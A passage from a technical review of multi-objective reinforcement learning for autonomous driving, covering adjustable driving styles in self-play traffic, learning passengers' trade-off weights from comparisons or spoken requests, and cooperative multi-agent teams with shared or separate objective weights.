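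The driving quality is a bigger concern. In a separate test, the team trained ten agents from different random starting points and ran them on seven routes of 300 to 800 metres, using 540 weight vectors per agent. On average, the car completed 57% of a route. Its driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and other infractions, was 42%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Surmann and colleagues describe the driving as robust, which is hard to reconcile with how often the car failed to finish such short routes.

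They also report a preference alignment of 11.3 degrees, the average angle between the weights and the critic's estimates. A critic that rated all four styles equally, whatever the weights, would be off by 35 to 40 degrees on average if the weights were spread evenly, so the critic clearly responds to the passenger. But the figure describes the critic's estimates, not the car's behaviour. A version of the car with a simpler image network had nearly the same angle, 11.33 degrees, but completed only 33% of its routes. Training had also pushed a closely related angle down. And because the figure uses the raw weights, even a perfect agent wouldn't score zero, as Ben's case shows.

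The study took place entirely in simulation, and the car ignored traffic lights. The researchers drew the weights themselves, so the study did not test how a real passenger would choose them. Segmentation images also make the task easier than it would be on a road. With ordinary colour images, the driving score fell to 23%.

### A road full of different drivers

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars in a scene, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025 in "Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play". Their policy trained for ten days over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without recordings of human driving. In a long self-play test, it went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

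GIGAFLOW controls every car with a copy of one policy but gives each car its own reward, so the cars don't all drive alike. The policy is weight-conditioned, and each car in a scene gets its own random coefficients, such as the size of its penalty for a collision. The same network therefore learns to drive recklessly with some coefficients and timidly with others. The successors described below combine the rewards into a single number at every step, so unlike the CARLA car, they have no vector of value estimates.

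*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) shows why variety matters. A policy trained by self-play with one simple, fixed reward learned to rely on the habits of its own copies. In 1,000 demanding scenarios taken from real traffic, it caused a collision in 0.5% when the surrounding cars ran the same kind of policy, 4.0% when they followed a standard rule-based model, and 21.2% when they were replayed recordings of human drivers, which can't react.

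Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, therefore includes a network trained in the style of GIGAFLOW, with ten random coefficients per driver. Fixing these coefficients gives three kinds of traffic. Four of the settings are as follows.

| Setting | Range in training | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which the driver pays a penalty | 5 to 50 m/s | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Time to collision below which the driver pays a penalty | 0 to 10 s | 1 | 3 | 8 |
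| Base penalty for a collision | 0 to 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.033 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |

The time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Both it and the car's speed have thresholds, like the diver's limit of 10 steps in Deep Sea Treasure. Each tenth of a second above the speed limit or below the minimum time to collision carries a penalty of 0.1. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 1, so one second of speeding cancels the reward for arriving.

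The aggressive drivers collided more often than the others, and in recorded scenes they tailgated and changed lanes to overtake. The cautious driver made many more harsh manoeuvres than the normal driver, even though its penalty for them is more than twice as large. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to its low speed limit, which makes it brake often, and its large following gap, which takes constant adjustment. They tested this by changing one setting of the normal driver at a time. Halving the speed limit raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 4.83 per episode, almost as much as removing the comfort penalty altogether (5.12).

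Other settings had weaker effects. Cutting the penalty for deviating from the lane's direction to about a fiftieth made no visible difference. Reducing the base penalty for a collision from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9%, or from 37 scenarios to 49, a difference that may be due to chance. The effect may be weak because every collision also adds a penalty of 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, so at 10 m/s the total penalty falls only from 4 to 1.3.

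Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, trained a network with the same recipe and tested it at the normal and aggressive coefficients and halfway between them. BehaviorBench gives a drive zero points if it fails and otherwise scores it for comfort and lane keeping. The average score was 58.5 at the normal setting, 64.2 halfway and 69.9 at the aggressive setting. At-fault collisions rose from 3.75% to 4.03% and then 4.38%. The halfway driver was almost exactly in the middle on both measures, as a user would want from a slider. The aggressive driver scored best despite its extra collisions because the normal one often waited too long and ran out of time.

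Wei and colleagues used this family of styles to repair such failures. Their program goes back to a point before the failure and reruns the same network in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry succeeds without causing new trouble for other vehicles, and succeeds again in a second run, the network learns to drive that way at its normal setting. This raised the normal driver's score to 66.6 and lowered its at-fault collisions to 2.57%.

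It also changed what the settings mean. Afterwards, the halfway and aggressive drivers scored almost the same (73.55 and 73.60), and the aggressive driver had fewer at-fault collisions than the normal one (1.92% against 2.57%), although results varied enough between training runs that the order is uncertain. This is good for anyone who wants a single capable driver, but it may have drawbacks for a passenger, because the normal setting now drives more like the settings on either side of it. Wei and colleagues didn't check whether the styles still differed in speed or smoothness.

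### What emerged in Tartu and what broke

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policies on a real car. The coefficients were drawn at random in training, but for the tests the researchers set the penalties and lane-keeping rewards to their maximum.

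Some sensible behaviour appeared without any reward for it. The better of the two models moved to the correct lane before turning in 127 of the 128 scenarios that started it in the wrong one. In 63 scenarios, two cars were on course to collide at a junction or roundabout, and they always avoided the collision. But in 59% of these cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the line where the side-road car should yield changed the outcome in only one scenario, so the policy was apparently ignoring the line. The policy let a waiting pedestrian cross in 39% of cases.

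No setting of the coefficients could fix this, because none of them concerns yield lines or pedestrians' right of way. A user can only adjust trade-offs between things the designer put in the reward.

In the simulator, a coefficient set the penalty for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line. The penalty was already at its maximum, and raising it further would only have made the detour more attractive. Most of the other violations came from a difference in how CARLA defines running a red light. On one set of CARLA test routes, the model had a driving score of 29, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW.

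Sisask and colleagues also recorded how behaviour varied with the coefficients during the last tenth of training. Cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so was very low, but raising it above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no further difference. The coefficient that shifts a car's preferred position within the lane worked almost perfectly, except near the right-hand end of its range, where the edge of the road interfered.

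Collisions depended on both drivers. In 49% of them, one of the cars had a collision coefficient below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a car. When one driver was careless, the other driver's coefficient hardly mattered. The researchers suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do. A passenger therefore gains little safety by raising their own car's collision coefficient if the danger comes from another driver.

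### Weights for a passenger and weights for traffic

The random coefficients in these studies are meant to fill the road with different drivers, not to represent anyone's wishes, and after training the researchers usually pick one setting and keep it. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, for example, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a driver by self-play with twelve random coefficients, then taught a camera-based network to imitate it under the same coefficients. In tests, the network always receives one "careful-driver" setting, with the largest penalties used in training for collisions, leaving the road, harsh manoeuvres and red lights.

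On HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings, the careful driver scored 38.5 on average, against 35.7 for the same type of network trained to copy human drivers. The careful driver's collisions were also slower, at 1.95 m/s on average against 5.27 m/s. It did worse in the hardest scenarios (21.6 against 32.5), where other vehicles try to cause collisions. It gave way to those vehicles and often got stuck, while the imitator tended to drive fast and leave them behind. A bolder setting was possible in principle, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that this sometimes helps, but Rowe and colleagues report no other settings.

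Simulating traffic for training and driving a passenger call for different designs. Training traffic should include terrible drivers, so in Tartu the collision coefficient goes down to zero, and some cars largely ignore collisions. Nobody should offer a passenger that setting. Surmann and colleagues keep the collision penalty in the core reward, where the weights can't change it. Anyone turning a self-play network into a product would have to restrict the range of its coefficients in a similar way.

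Predictability also matters more to a passenger. If a coefficient does nothing over most of its range, the traffic may still be varied enough, but a passenger who turns the dial and feels no change has reason to complain. A passenger also has reason to complain about a cautious setting that brakes harshly, whereas such a driver is useful as traffic because it is awkward. The rule-based planner in BehaviorBench scored 20.8 among aggressive drivers but only 8.4 among cautious ones, who blocked its way by yielding.

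### What adjustability costs

A network that has to learn many styles may drive less well in each of them. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained one policy by self-play with a fixed reward and another with random weights on three objectives: reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In 10,000 new scenarios, the policy with the fixed reward reached its goal without a collision 99.29% of the time and the one with adjustable weights 94.70%, so the adjustable policy failed more than seven times as often. If arrivals with a collision also count, the figures are 99.64% and 96.60%.

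The result comes from four training runs per method and is far too large to be noise, but it's hard to interpret. The adjustable policy is the team's small reproduction of the idea behind GIGAFLOW. Both policies trained for 1.5 billion steps, while BehaviorBench's networks trained for 100 billion. A network that covers many objectives needs more experience than one with a single objective, so a short training run puts it at a disadvantage that might shrink with longer training.

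Marvi and colleagues also don't state which weights the adjustable policy received in the test. This matters because a policy that gives collisions little weight should have more of them. One policy controlled all 32 cars in each scene, so if the weights varied from car to car as in training, even careful cars would have met reckless ones. Those encounters can't fully explain the gap, because the adjustable version still trailed by 6.15 and 8.59 points in two further tests on other datasets, where the policy drove only one car among replayed traffic.

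The fixed policy has a collision rate of 1.92%, but it supposedly reached the goal without a collision in 99.29% of cases. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same set of drives, and the collision rates are best left out of the comparison.

An extra input does not in itself worsen performance. Marvi and colleagues' own method also gives the network a number that changes its behaviour. Half of the cars in each training episode earn a bonus for making their nearest neighbours less certain about what to do, and the other half learn to drive among them. When tested as an ordinary driver, this policy succeeded 99.41% of the time, slightly more often than the one without the input. Its ordinary drivers always have the same reward, so the worse performance in the other experiment more likely comes from having to serve different objectives, which is also how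 Marvi and colleagues explain it.

Evidence from larger training runs points the other way, though it is no better controlled. Wei and colleagues' adjustable network, before any repairs, outscored BehaviorBench's fixed-reward policy in all eight kinds of traffic, for instance by 49.0 to 45.1 among rule-based cars. Both trained for 100 billion steps. But the fixed reward covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, while the benchmark also gives points for comfort and lane keeping, which the adjustable network had been trained on. The two networks also used different sets of actions. GIGAFLOW's results show that an adjustable policy can drive very well after enough training, but not whether a fixed one would have driven better.

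The figure of 4.59 points is therefore good evidence that adjustability reduces performance for a small network with three weights and a short training run, but weak evidence that it does so with larger networks, more weights or longer training. A proper test would train one adjustable network and several fixed ones with the same reward terms, actions and number of steps, compare them at each fixed network's weights, and repeat this with longer training. Surmann and colleagues' car needs the same comparison. They didn't train a car with a single fixed style, so nobody knows how much of its poor route completion comes from having four adjustable styles and how much comes from the difficulty of driving from a camera.

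## Finding out which trade-off a passenger wants

A passenger in Surmann and colleagues' CARLA car would first have to supply four weights that sum to one. Few people could put a number such as 0.35 on how much comfort matters to them, and the same number would mean something else in a car with different reward formulas. The effect of a weight is also hard to guess. In the commuting example, a large increase in the weight on time changed nothing, but a small further increase switched the commuter to the metro.

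### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to let passengers set the weights themselves. Many cars already have a crude version of this in their "sport", "comfort" and "eco" modes. This method is quick, and a passenger who dislikes the result can try another setting. But with four or five sliders that affect one another, passengers face the same trial and error that reward designers complain about.

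A car could instead display several possible trips and let the passenger choose, as Roijers and colleagues suggested for the town council. One might take 22 minutes with hardly any jolts, another 17 minutes with some hard braking. The passenger doesn't have to set any weights and can have any kind of preference. Someone with a ferry to catch, for example, can pick a trip that is fast enough. But somebody has to compute the trips beforehand, and it's hard to judge from a screen how queasy a ride will make you.

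The passenger could also take two rides and say which was better. The comparison is easy to make, but each one gives little information, so the car needs many of them. Or the passenger could say "I'm late for work", which takes almost no effort, but someone else then has to translate it into weights.

### From comparisons to weights

The usual way to turn comparisons into a utility function is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that people tend to prefer the option with the higher utility but sometimes answer differently, especially when the options are close. If the passenger has weights **w**, and **r**(*a*) lists the total rewards of ride *a*, the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is

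$$P(a \succ b \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(a)}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(a)} + e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(b)}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast ride loses 1 point for slowness and 3 for discomfort, while a slow ride loses 3 for slowness and 1 for discomfort. The program assigns equal probability to three possible values of the passenger's weight on speed. The passenger then says that the slow ride was better.

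| Weight on speed | Slow ride's score | Fast ride's score | Chance of preferring the slow ride | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.4 | −2.6 | 77% | 33% | 51% |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | −2.6 | −1.4 | 23% | 33% | 15% |

The program multiplies each belief by the chance of the answer it received and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Its average estimate of the weight on speed falls from 0.50 to 0.39, and a second identical answer would lower it to 0.32. An occasional inconsistent answer does little harm because it moves the estimate only part of the way back.

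The model assumes that the passenger can always choose between two rides. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, question this for conflicting goals such as speed and safety. Researchers commonly throw away the pairs that a person can't decide between. Drago and colleagues would let people answer "I can't compare these", since that answer shows where the goals conflict. But they prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles such answers sensibly gives a convex learning problem, meaning one in which every downhill path leads to the best fit. The car also needs another way to choose when the passenger can't compare the rides.

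### Alice, Bob and Zoey

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, used the Bradley-Terry model to learn the trade-off weights of three simulated passengers on a three-lane highway. A planner, rather than a trained policy, controls the car. Four times a second, it works out which course of action for the next ten seconds scores best under the weights, then carries out the first step. These weights play the same role as those of a weight-conditioned policy, so the method for learning them could work with either design.

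The passenger's weights apply to the penalties for driving below the top speed of 25 m/s, accelerating, and motion sickness. The penalty for collision risk has a fixed weight.

Mo and colleagues measure sickness on the Motion Illness Symptoms Classification scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). Sickness builds up over a ride, so the car's current acceleration alone isn't enough to calculate it. A model from earlier research predicts the score from the car's movements, where the passenger is looking, and two numbers for the passenger's susceptibility. Mo and colleagues tested each passenger at low, medium and high susceptibility.

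Each passenger has a formula that produces an emotion score at every moment:

- Alice's score is the car's speed.
- Bob's score is the speed minus 2 times the forward acceleration or braking, 3 times the sideways acceleration and 4 times the sickness score.
- Zoey's score is the speed as a fraction of 25 m/s while her sickness stays below 1. From 1 upwards, it is −1,000 times her sickness.

The program averages the emotion score over each ride, which lasts up to a minute, and treats the ride with the higher average of any two as the one the passenger prefers. After every eight rides, it selects at most eight pairs whose preferred ride is hardest to predict, because predictable results add little information, and uses them to update the weights. It starts with equal weights and learns from 256 rides in each scenario. Mo and colleagues then compared the initial and final weights on the same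 four test rides.

| Passenger, susceptibility | Speed (m/s) | Sickness | Mean emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, low | 17.34 → 18.81 | 0.244 → 0.388 | 17.34 → 18.82 |
| Alice, medium | 19.82 → 20.07 | 0.472 → 0.735 | 19.82 → 20.07 |
| Alice, high | 17.94 → 19.83 | 0.553 → 1.136 | 17.94 → 19.84 |
| Bob, low | 17.19 → 17.16 | 0.254 → 0.229 | 15.43 → 15.49 |
| Bob, medium | 18.41 → 17.17 | 0.449 → 0.365 | 15.85 → 15.10 |
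| Bob, high | 16.48 → 17.22 | 0.510 → 0.594 | 13.78 → 14.09 |
| Zoey, low | 17.31 → 19.02 | 0.252 → 0.398 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| Zoey, medium | 18.66 → 18.89 | 0.466 → 0.595 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| Zoey, high | 18.64 → 18.89 | 0.559 → 0.647 | 0.75 → −33.25 |

Mean emotion improved in seven of the nine scenarios. Alice's sickness score rose along with her speed, but that counts as a success because her formula doesn't include sickness. Some of the gains are fragile. At low and medium susceptibility, Alice's average rose only because one of her four test rides improved, and Bob's gain at low susceptibility is tiny.

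The learned weights also don't show what a passenger cares about, so displaying them to the passenger could be misleading. Bob's emotion formula is the same however susceptible he is to sickness, yet his learned weight on sickness was 0.81 when he was least susceptible. When he was most susceptible, it was 0.03, and the weight on acceleration was 0.42. Since acceleration causes sickness, a planner can protect Bob by avoiding either one, and different weights explain his choices about equally well. The planner's cost formulas also differ from his emotion formula; for instance, they square the acceleration.

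Using three objectives didn't clearly help either. Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment with only speed and acceleration, and again with only speed and sickness. Each two-objective version gave the highest mean emotion in four scenarios, and the three-objective version did so in one.

A real passenger would face further problems. Learning took up to 256 minutes of riding per scenario. The car would also have to read emotions from a sensor, and it could mistake a frown at a phone for a reaction to the ride. The ride was sometimes violent, with sideways acceleration reaching 11.7 m/s² when a backup command replaced the planner's, although the limit was 2.2 m/s².

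### Why the weights let Zoey get sick

Zoey's average of −33.25 comes from one of four test rides, in which her sickness peaked at 1.079 and stayed at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds. In the other three rides, it stayed below 0.9.

The planner's sickness cost rises steeply between 0.75 and 1, but a gain in speed can still outweigh it. At Zoey's learned weights (0.610 on speed and 0.059 on sickness), letting her sickness rise from 0.9 to 1.08 adds about 0.014 to the cost of a step, while driving at 20.5 m/s instead of 18.9 subtracts about 0.017. If the other costs are ignored, speeding up therefore lowers the planner's total cost, even though Zoey's own score drops from about 0.8 to −1,080.

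Pairwise comparisons make this worse because they record which ride was better but not by how much. A ride that averages −135 loses one comparison, just as a slightly slow ride does. If most of the compared rides stay below the threshold, the faster ride in each pair usually wins, and the program learns that Zoey likes speed. This probably helps explain why her weight on sickness fell from a third to 0.059.

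Zoey needs a limit, like the diver in Deep Sea Treasure. Mo and colleagues note that their method does not require the sickness score to stay below 1. Adding that requirement to the planner would address the problem more directly than collecting more comparisons, but the car would first have to find out that she has a threshold and where it is. It would also need an accurate forecast of her sickness.

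### How many questions it takes

In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026), Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues tried to reduce the number of rides. They tuned five weights in a car's planner, covering acceleration, braking, cornering and two kinds of jerk. Their passenger was also simulated, but from real data. Of two rides, it preferred the one closer to how a particular person had driven. In an earlier study, *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), the group built driver models from 22 laps of a 2.4 km test track by people told to drive either comfortably or quickly.

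Before asking any questions, the program ran 100 simulated trials and scored them by how well they matched a range of human drivers. A program that relied on comparisons alone needed 10 to 15 questions, or 20 to 30 rides, to reach the same starting point. Using the simulated trials also led to fewer bad rides being proposed afterwards, which matters when the passenger has to sit through them. A passenger whose tastes differ from those of other drivers would benefit less.

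Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume the weights are known and use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn the rewards instead. A teacher watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the one that is better for someone with, say, a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety. The program learns a vector reward from these choices and uses it to train a weight-conditioned policy.

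They prove that a teacher who answers every such question without contradiction gives enough information to find the best policy for any weights. These policies cover the whole front if it bulges outwards. For fronts of other shapes, including the one in Deep Sea Treasure, asking about each objective separately is enough, because the answers show which policies dominate others. The proof relies on comparing every policy with every other, which is practical only in tiny problems.

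In the experiments, a script computed the teacher's answers from the true rewards. On Deep Sea Treasure, the method did about as well as one that received those rewards directly. It did better on a simulated highway with rewards for speed, keeping right and avoiding collisions. The learned rewards were presumably easier to train on, since they can't describe the goals better than the rewards that define them. Each round of questions required 3,000 answers, covering 300 pairs of clips under ten sets of weights, which is far too many for a person. Even if the method learned the rewards perfectly, it would not show which weights a passenger wants.

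The best evidence that real people can answer enough questions comes from medicine. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare policies for allocating donor hearts by their overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant and fairness. Participants needed about 40 questions each on average. The researchers avoided asking whether patient A or patient B should get a heart, because that mixes up what people want the system to achieve with how it should achieve it. Passengers could likewise compare whole rides instead of judging whether the car should have overtaken a particular van.

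Participants could also explain their answers in writing. Language models given these explanations predicted people's choices no better than the learned linear weights did, which is encouraging for weighted sums. But the questions were about averages over many patients, which mostly hide one person's threshold. Zilberstein and colleagues also have a practical reason to assume linear utility. They prove that if we know only that people prefer more of each objective, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

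### What real drivers do

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, looked for trade-offs in drivers' behavior instead of asking drivers about them. They used drone recordings of 4,396 traffic situations at an intersection, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. For each situation, they scored the driver's options on safety and progress and tested two explanations of the choice. One was a weighted sum of the two scores, and the other was a "good enough" rule, under which a driver judges an option by its progress if it is safe enough and by its safety otherwise.

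In one example, a driver wants to turn right while another car approaches. Waiting scores 0.5 on safety and 0.1 on progress, while turning scores −0.9 on safety and 1 on progress. Waiting is the better choice only if the weight on safety is above 0.39.

Some set of weights could explain the driver's choice in every recorded situation, whereas a safety threshold could explain it in 57% to 100% of them, depending on the place and on how the drivers were assumed to reason about each other. This is weaker evidence for weights than it seems, because when one option is safer and the other faster, some weight can always justify either choice.

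The estimated weights clustered near the two ends of the scale, and Sarkar and colleagues infer that drivers tend to focus on either safety or progress. The thresholds clustered near the middle and varied less with the driver's speed. But the estimation method may have produced much of this contrast. Among all the weights that explain a choice, it selects the ones that give the chosen option the highest score. In the example, that means a safety weight of 1 for a driver who waits and 0 for one who turns. For thresholds, the researchers plotted the middle of the range that fits the driver's choice.

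Their prediction test is more informative. They used 80% of the data to estimate how the trade-off depends on the situation, then predicted drivers' choices in the rest. These predictions were more accurate than ones that assumed equal weights, whichever model of drivers' reasoning they used. Weighted sums predicted better at the intersection and roundabouts, while thresholds predicted better at pedestrian crossings, though with only 288 cases. A single set of weights for a whole trip may therefore be too simple even for one person. People may also want a gentler ride as passengers than they give themselves as drivers, but recordings of driving can't show whether they do.

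### Requests in words

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to respond to written requests such as "I'm in a rush". For each of twenty traffic scenarios, they wrote nine requests, with three levels of directness for each of three driving styles (aggressive, neutral and conservative). From each request and a description of the scenario, a large language model proposed weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. It also proposed a preferred speed, a minimum time to collision and limits on harsh manoeuvres. Experts reviewed these values, and the team used the resulting rewards to fine-tune the driving network. While driving, the network receives the request but not the weights.

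Adjusting the weights to the request clearly changed the car's speed, which averaged 7.72 m/s after aggressive requests and 6.18 m/s after conservative ones. When the team kept the weights fixed and varied only the thresholds, the speeds were almost the same, at 7.86 and 7.75 m/s. Adjusting the weights mainly slowed the conservative style. The aggressive style was no faster than with fixed weights and its trips took longer (26.9 seconds against 19.7), although it scored higher on the benchmark's measure of efficiency. It also completed fewer routes successfully than the conservative style, 67.4% against 71.6%.

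People took part in this study only in a simulator or as viewers. Five evaluators watched clips from this car and two others and rated how well each matched the request. All five gave the new car the highest rating for every style in all four types of scenario. However, the panel was very small, and the evaluators couldn't judge from a clip whether the ride would make them carsick.

Wang and colleagues also recorded thirty people driving in the simulator. They trained the car to imitate the habits of 25 of them and kept the other five to test it on unfamiliar drivers. Ten evaluators rated how similar its driving was to the originals. For the four drivers reported in detail, two from each group, the average ratings were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. Surmann and colleagues' method, with weights for speed and comfort calculated from each person's driving, got between 3.5 and 6.2. This suggests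 that a couple of weights capture little of a person's style, but the two methods also differ in their networks and training, so the weights may not be the main reason for the lower ratings.

Words can be more ambiguous than comparisons. A passenger who says "I'm tired" may want a gentle ride or a quick one, and the language model and the experts have to settle on one interpretation before training. When the meaning is unclear, the passenger could try one ride of each kind and say which was better.

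## Teams that share several goals

Some users direct a whole team. Someone who sends four drones to escort a vehicle cares how closely the group guards it and how likely the drones are to collide, but not which drone does what. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together to increase a shared reward. When there are several objectives, that reward is a vector, and the user chooses a trade-off for the whole team.

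*MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) collects more than ten test environments with several agents and several objectives. In one of them, simulated drones hover around a fixed target and earn rewards for staying close to it and for keeping away from each other. A user who puts more weight on closeness to the target gets a tighter formation and a higher risk of collisions. The Pareto front works as it does for a single agent, except that each point on it belongs to a joint policy, made up of one policy per agent.

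Learning is harder for a team than for one agent. Each drone sees only part of the scene, and its teammates keep changing their behaviour as they learn. The shared reward also doesn't reveal each drone's contribution, so a drone that contributes nothing gets as much as the others. Most of the methods below therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which a critic receives every agent's observations during training, and each agent then acts on its own observations.

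### How equal weights can fail

Suppose two agents each choose once whether to contribute (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1.5, 1.5) to two goals, and the team's utility is the smaller of the two totals. This utility would suit a team that brings food and water to a camp, where extra food can't replace missing water. The table shows the team's utility for each pair of choices.

| | Other agent: (4, 0) | Other agent: (0, 4) | Other agent: (1.5, 1.5) |
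|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Two specialists on different goals score 4, two generalists score 3, and two specialists on the same goal score 0.

Suppose both agents have the same weights, *w* on the first goal and 1 − *w* on the second, and each maximises the weighted sum of its own contribution. Specialising is worth 4*w* or 4(1 − *w*). The larger of these is always at least 2, so neither agent chooses the balanced option, which is worth 1.5. If *w* is above 0.5, both agents work on the first goal and the team scores 0. At exactly 0.5, the two specialisms tie, and if each agent tosses a coin to choose, the team scores 2 on average, less than two generalists would. But if one agent has a weight of 0.9 on the first goal and the other 0.1, they split the work and the team scores 4.

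Training both agents directly on the team's utility would avoid this in principle, since the best joint policy scores 4, but in practice they may get stuck as generalists. If both are generalists, an agent that specialises alone cuts the score from 3 to 1.5. The two generalist policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

Equal weights fail here partly because the team's utility function is non-linear. If it were linear, the team's weighted total would be the sum of the agents' weighted contributions, and each agent could maximise its own contribution under the team's weights. Separate weights can help only if one agent's best action depends on what the others do. The non-linear utility creates that dependence here, but it also arises when agents interfere with each other.

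### One set of weights for the whole team

MOMAland includes a tool that merges each reward vector into one number using fixed weights, so researchers can apply existing single-objective methods. Each new trade-off then needs a new training run. *MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in a journal in 2023) instead trains a weight-conditioned team, in which every agent receives the user's weights as an input.

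Each agent has a network that estimates a separate value for every objective and action, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum. During training, a mixing network combines the agents' values into team values, with a separate track for each objective. Its connections for the agents' values are never negative, so raising one agent's value can't lower the team's. Each agent can therefore choose its own best action without consulting the others, and the resulting joint action is the one the mixing network scores highest. The program also trains more often on weights in regions where it has found few good policies.

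Hu and colleagues tested MO-MIX on a task in which three agents should stay near three landmarks but far from each other. They compared it with QMIX, the single-objective method that MO-MIX extends, which they trained separately at 41 weight settings. MO-MIX's hypervolume was 17% higher (11,081 against 9,448) after 75,000 training episodes, while the QMIX runs took 1,025,000 in total. Increasing the number of settings to 101 raised QMIX's hypervolume only to 9,792. In a battle from the video game StarCraft II, with rewards for attacking and for avoiding losses, MO-MIX's hypervolume was 18% higher after 5 million training steps, compared with 41 million for QMIX.

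These results support training one network for many trade-offs. They don't test whether teammates should have the same weights, because the agents in each QMIX team also shared one set of weights. Agents with the same weights can still behave differently in MO-MIX, since each has its own network and observations.

### Separate weights for each agent

In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that identical weights can create conflict between teammates. Two cars at a junction without traffic lights may crash if both favour speed, or both wait if both favour safety. Their method, Preference Coordinated Multi-agent Policy Optimization (PCMA), learns separate weights for each agent.

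The team has a single score, *r*_team, which in many of the tasks is a reward for success and nothing otherwise. Each agent also gets a vector of guiding rewards, **r**ᵢ, such as how close it is to each landmark. Its full reward vector adds the team score to every guiding reward:

$$\mathbf{R}_i = r_{\text{team}}\,\mathbf{1} + \mathbf{r}_i.$$

Because the agent's weights **p**ᵢ sum to one, the weighted total becomes

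$$U_i = J_{\text{team}} + \mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{J}_i,$$

where *J*_team is the expected total of the team score and **J**ᵢ lists the expected totals of the guiding rewards. The weights shift the emphasis between the guiding rewards but never change how much the team score counts. Each assignment of weights to agents creates a slightly different game with its own Nash equilibria. The aim is to find the assignment and the equilibrium with the highest team score.

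At every step, each agent's planner, a small network, looks at what that agent observes and outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way to draw random non-negative numbers that sum to one. The program draws the agent's weights from it. The actor then chooses an action from the observation and the weights. One critic estimates the future team score, and a further critic for each agent estimates its guiding rewards separately. As with the truck, the weights merge an agent's separate advantages into one number. Training scales this number by λ₂ and adds it to the team's advantage:

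$$A_i = A^{\text{team}} + \lambda_2\,\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{A}_i^{\text{ind}}.$$

The planner learns only from the team advantage and a bonus, scaled by λ₁, for giving the agents different weights. It therefore gets no extra reward for choosing weights that make the guiding rewards easy to earn.

### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that differences between the agents' weights can improve the team score. Let *b*ᵢₖ measure how much the team score rises when agent *i* takes a small step towards its guiding objective *k*. If all *N* agents take one training step of size η, the team score improves by approximately

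$$\eta\sum_i \lVert\nabla_i J_{\text{team}}\rVert^2 \;+\; \eta N\,\bar{\mathbf{p}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{b}} \;+\; \eta\sum_i(\mathbf{p}_i-\bar{\mathbf{p}})\cdot(\mathbf{b}_i-\bar{\mathbf{b}}),$$

where a bar marks the average over agents. The first term comes from following the team score itself. It is never negative, but it is hard to estimate when successes are rare. The second depends on the average weights, and the last on how the agents differ from the average.

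The theorem assumes that, for some positive κ, every agent whose weights differ from the average satisfies

$$(\mathbf{p}_i-\bar{\mathbf{p}})\cdot(\mathbf{b}_i-\bar{\mathbf{b}}) \;\ge\; \kappa\,\lVert\mathbf{p}_i-\bar{\mathbf{p}}\rVert^2.$$

The last term is then at least ηκ times the sum of the agents' squared distances from the average weights, so the minimum improvement guaranteed by that term grows with diversity.

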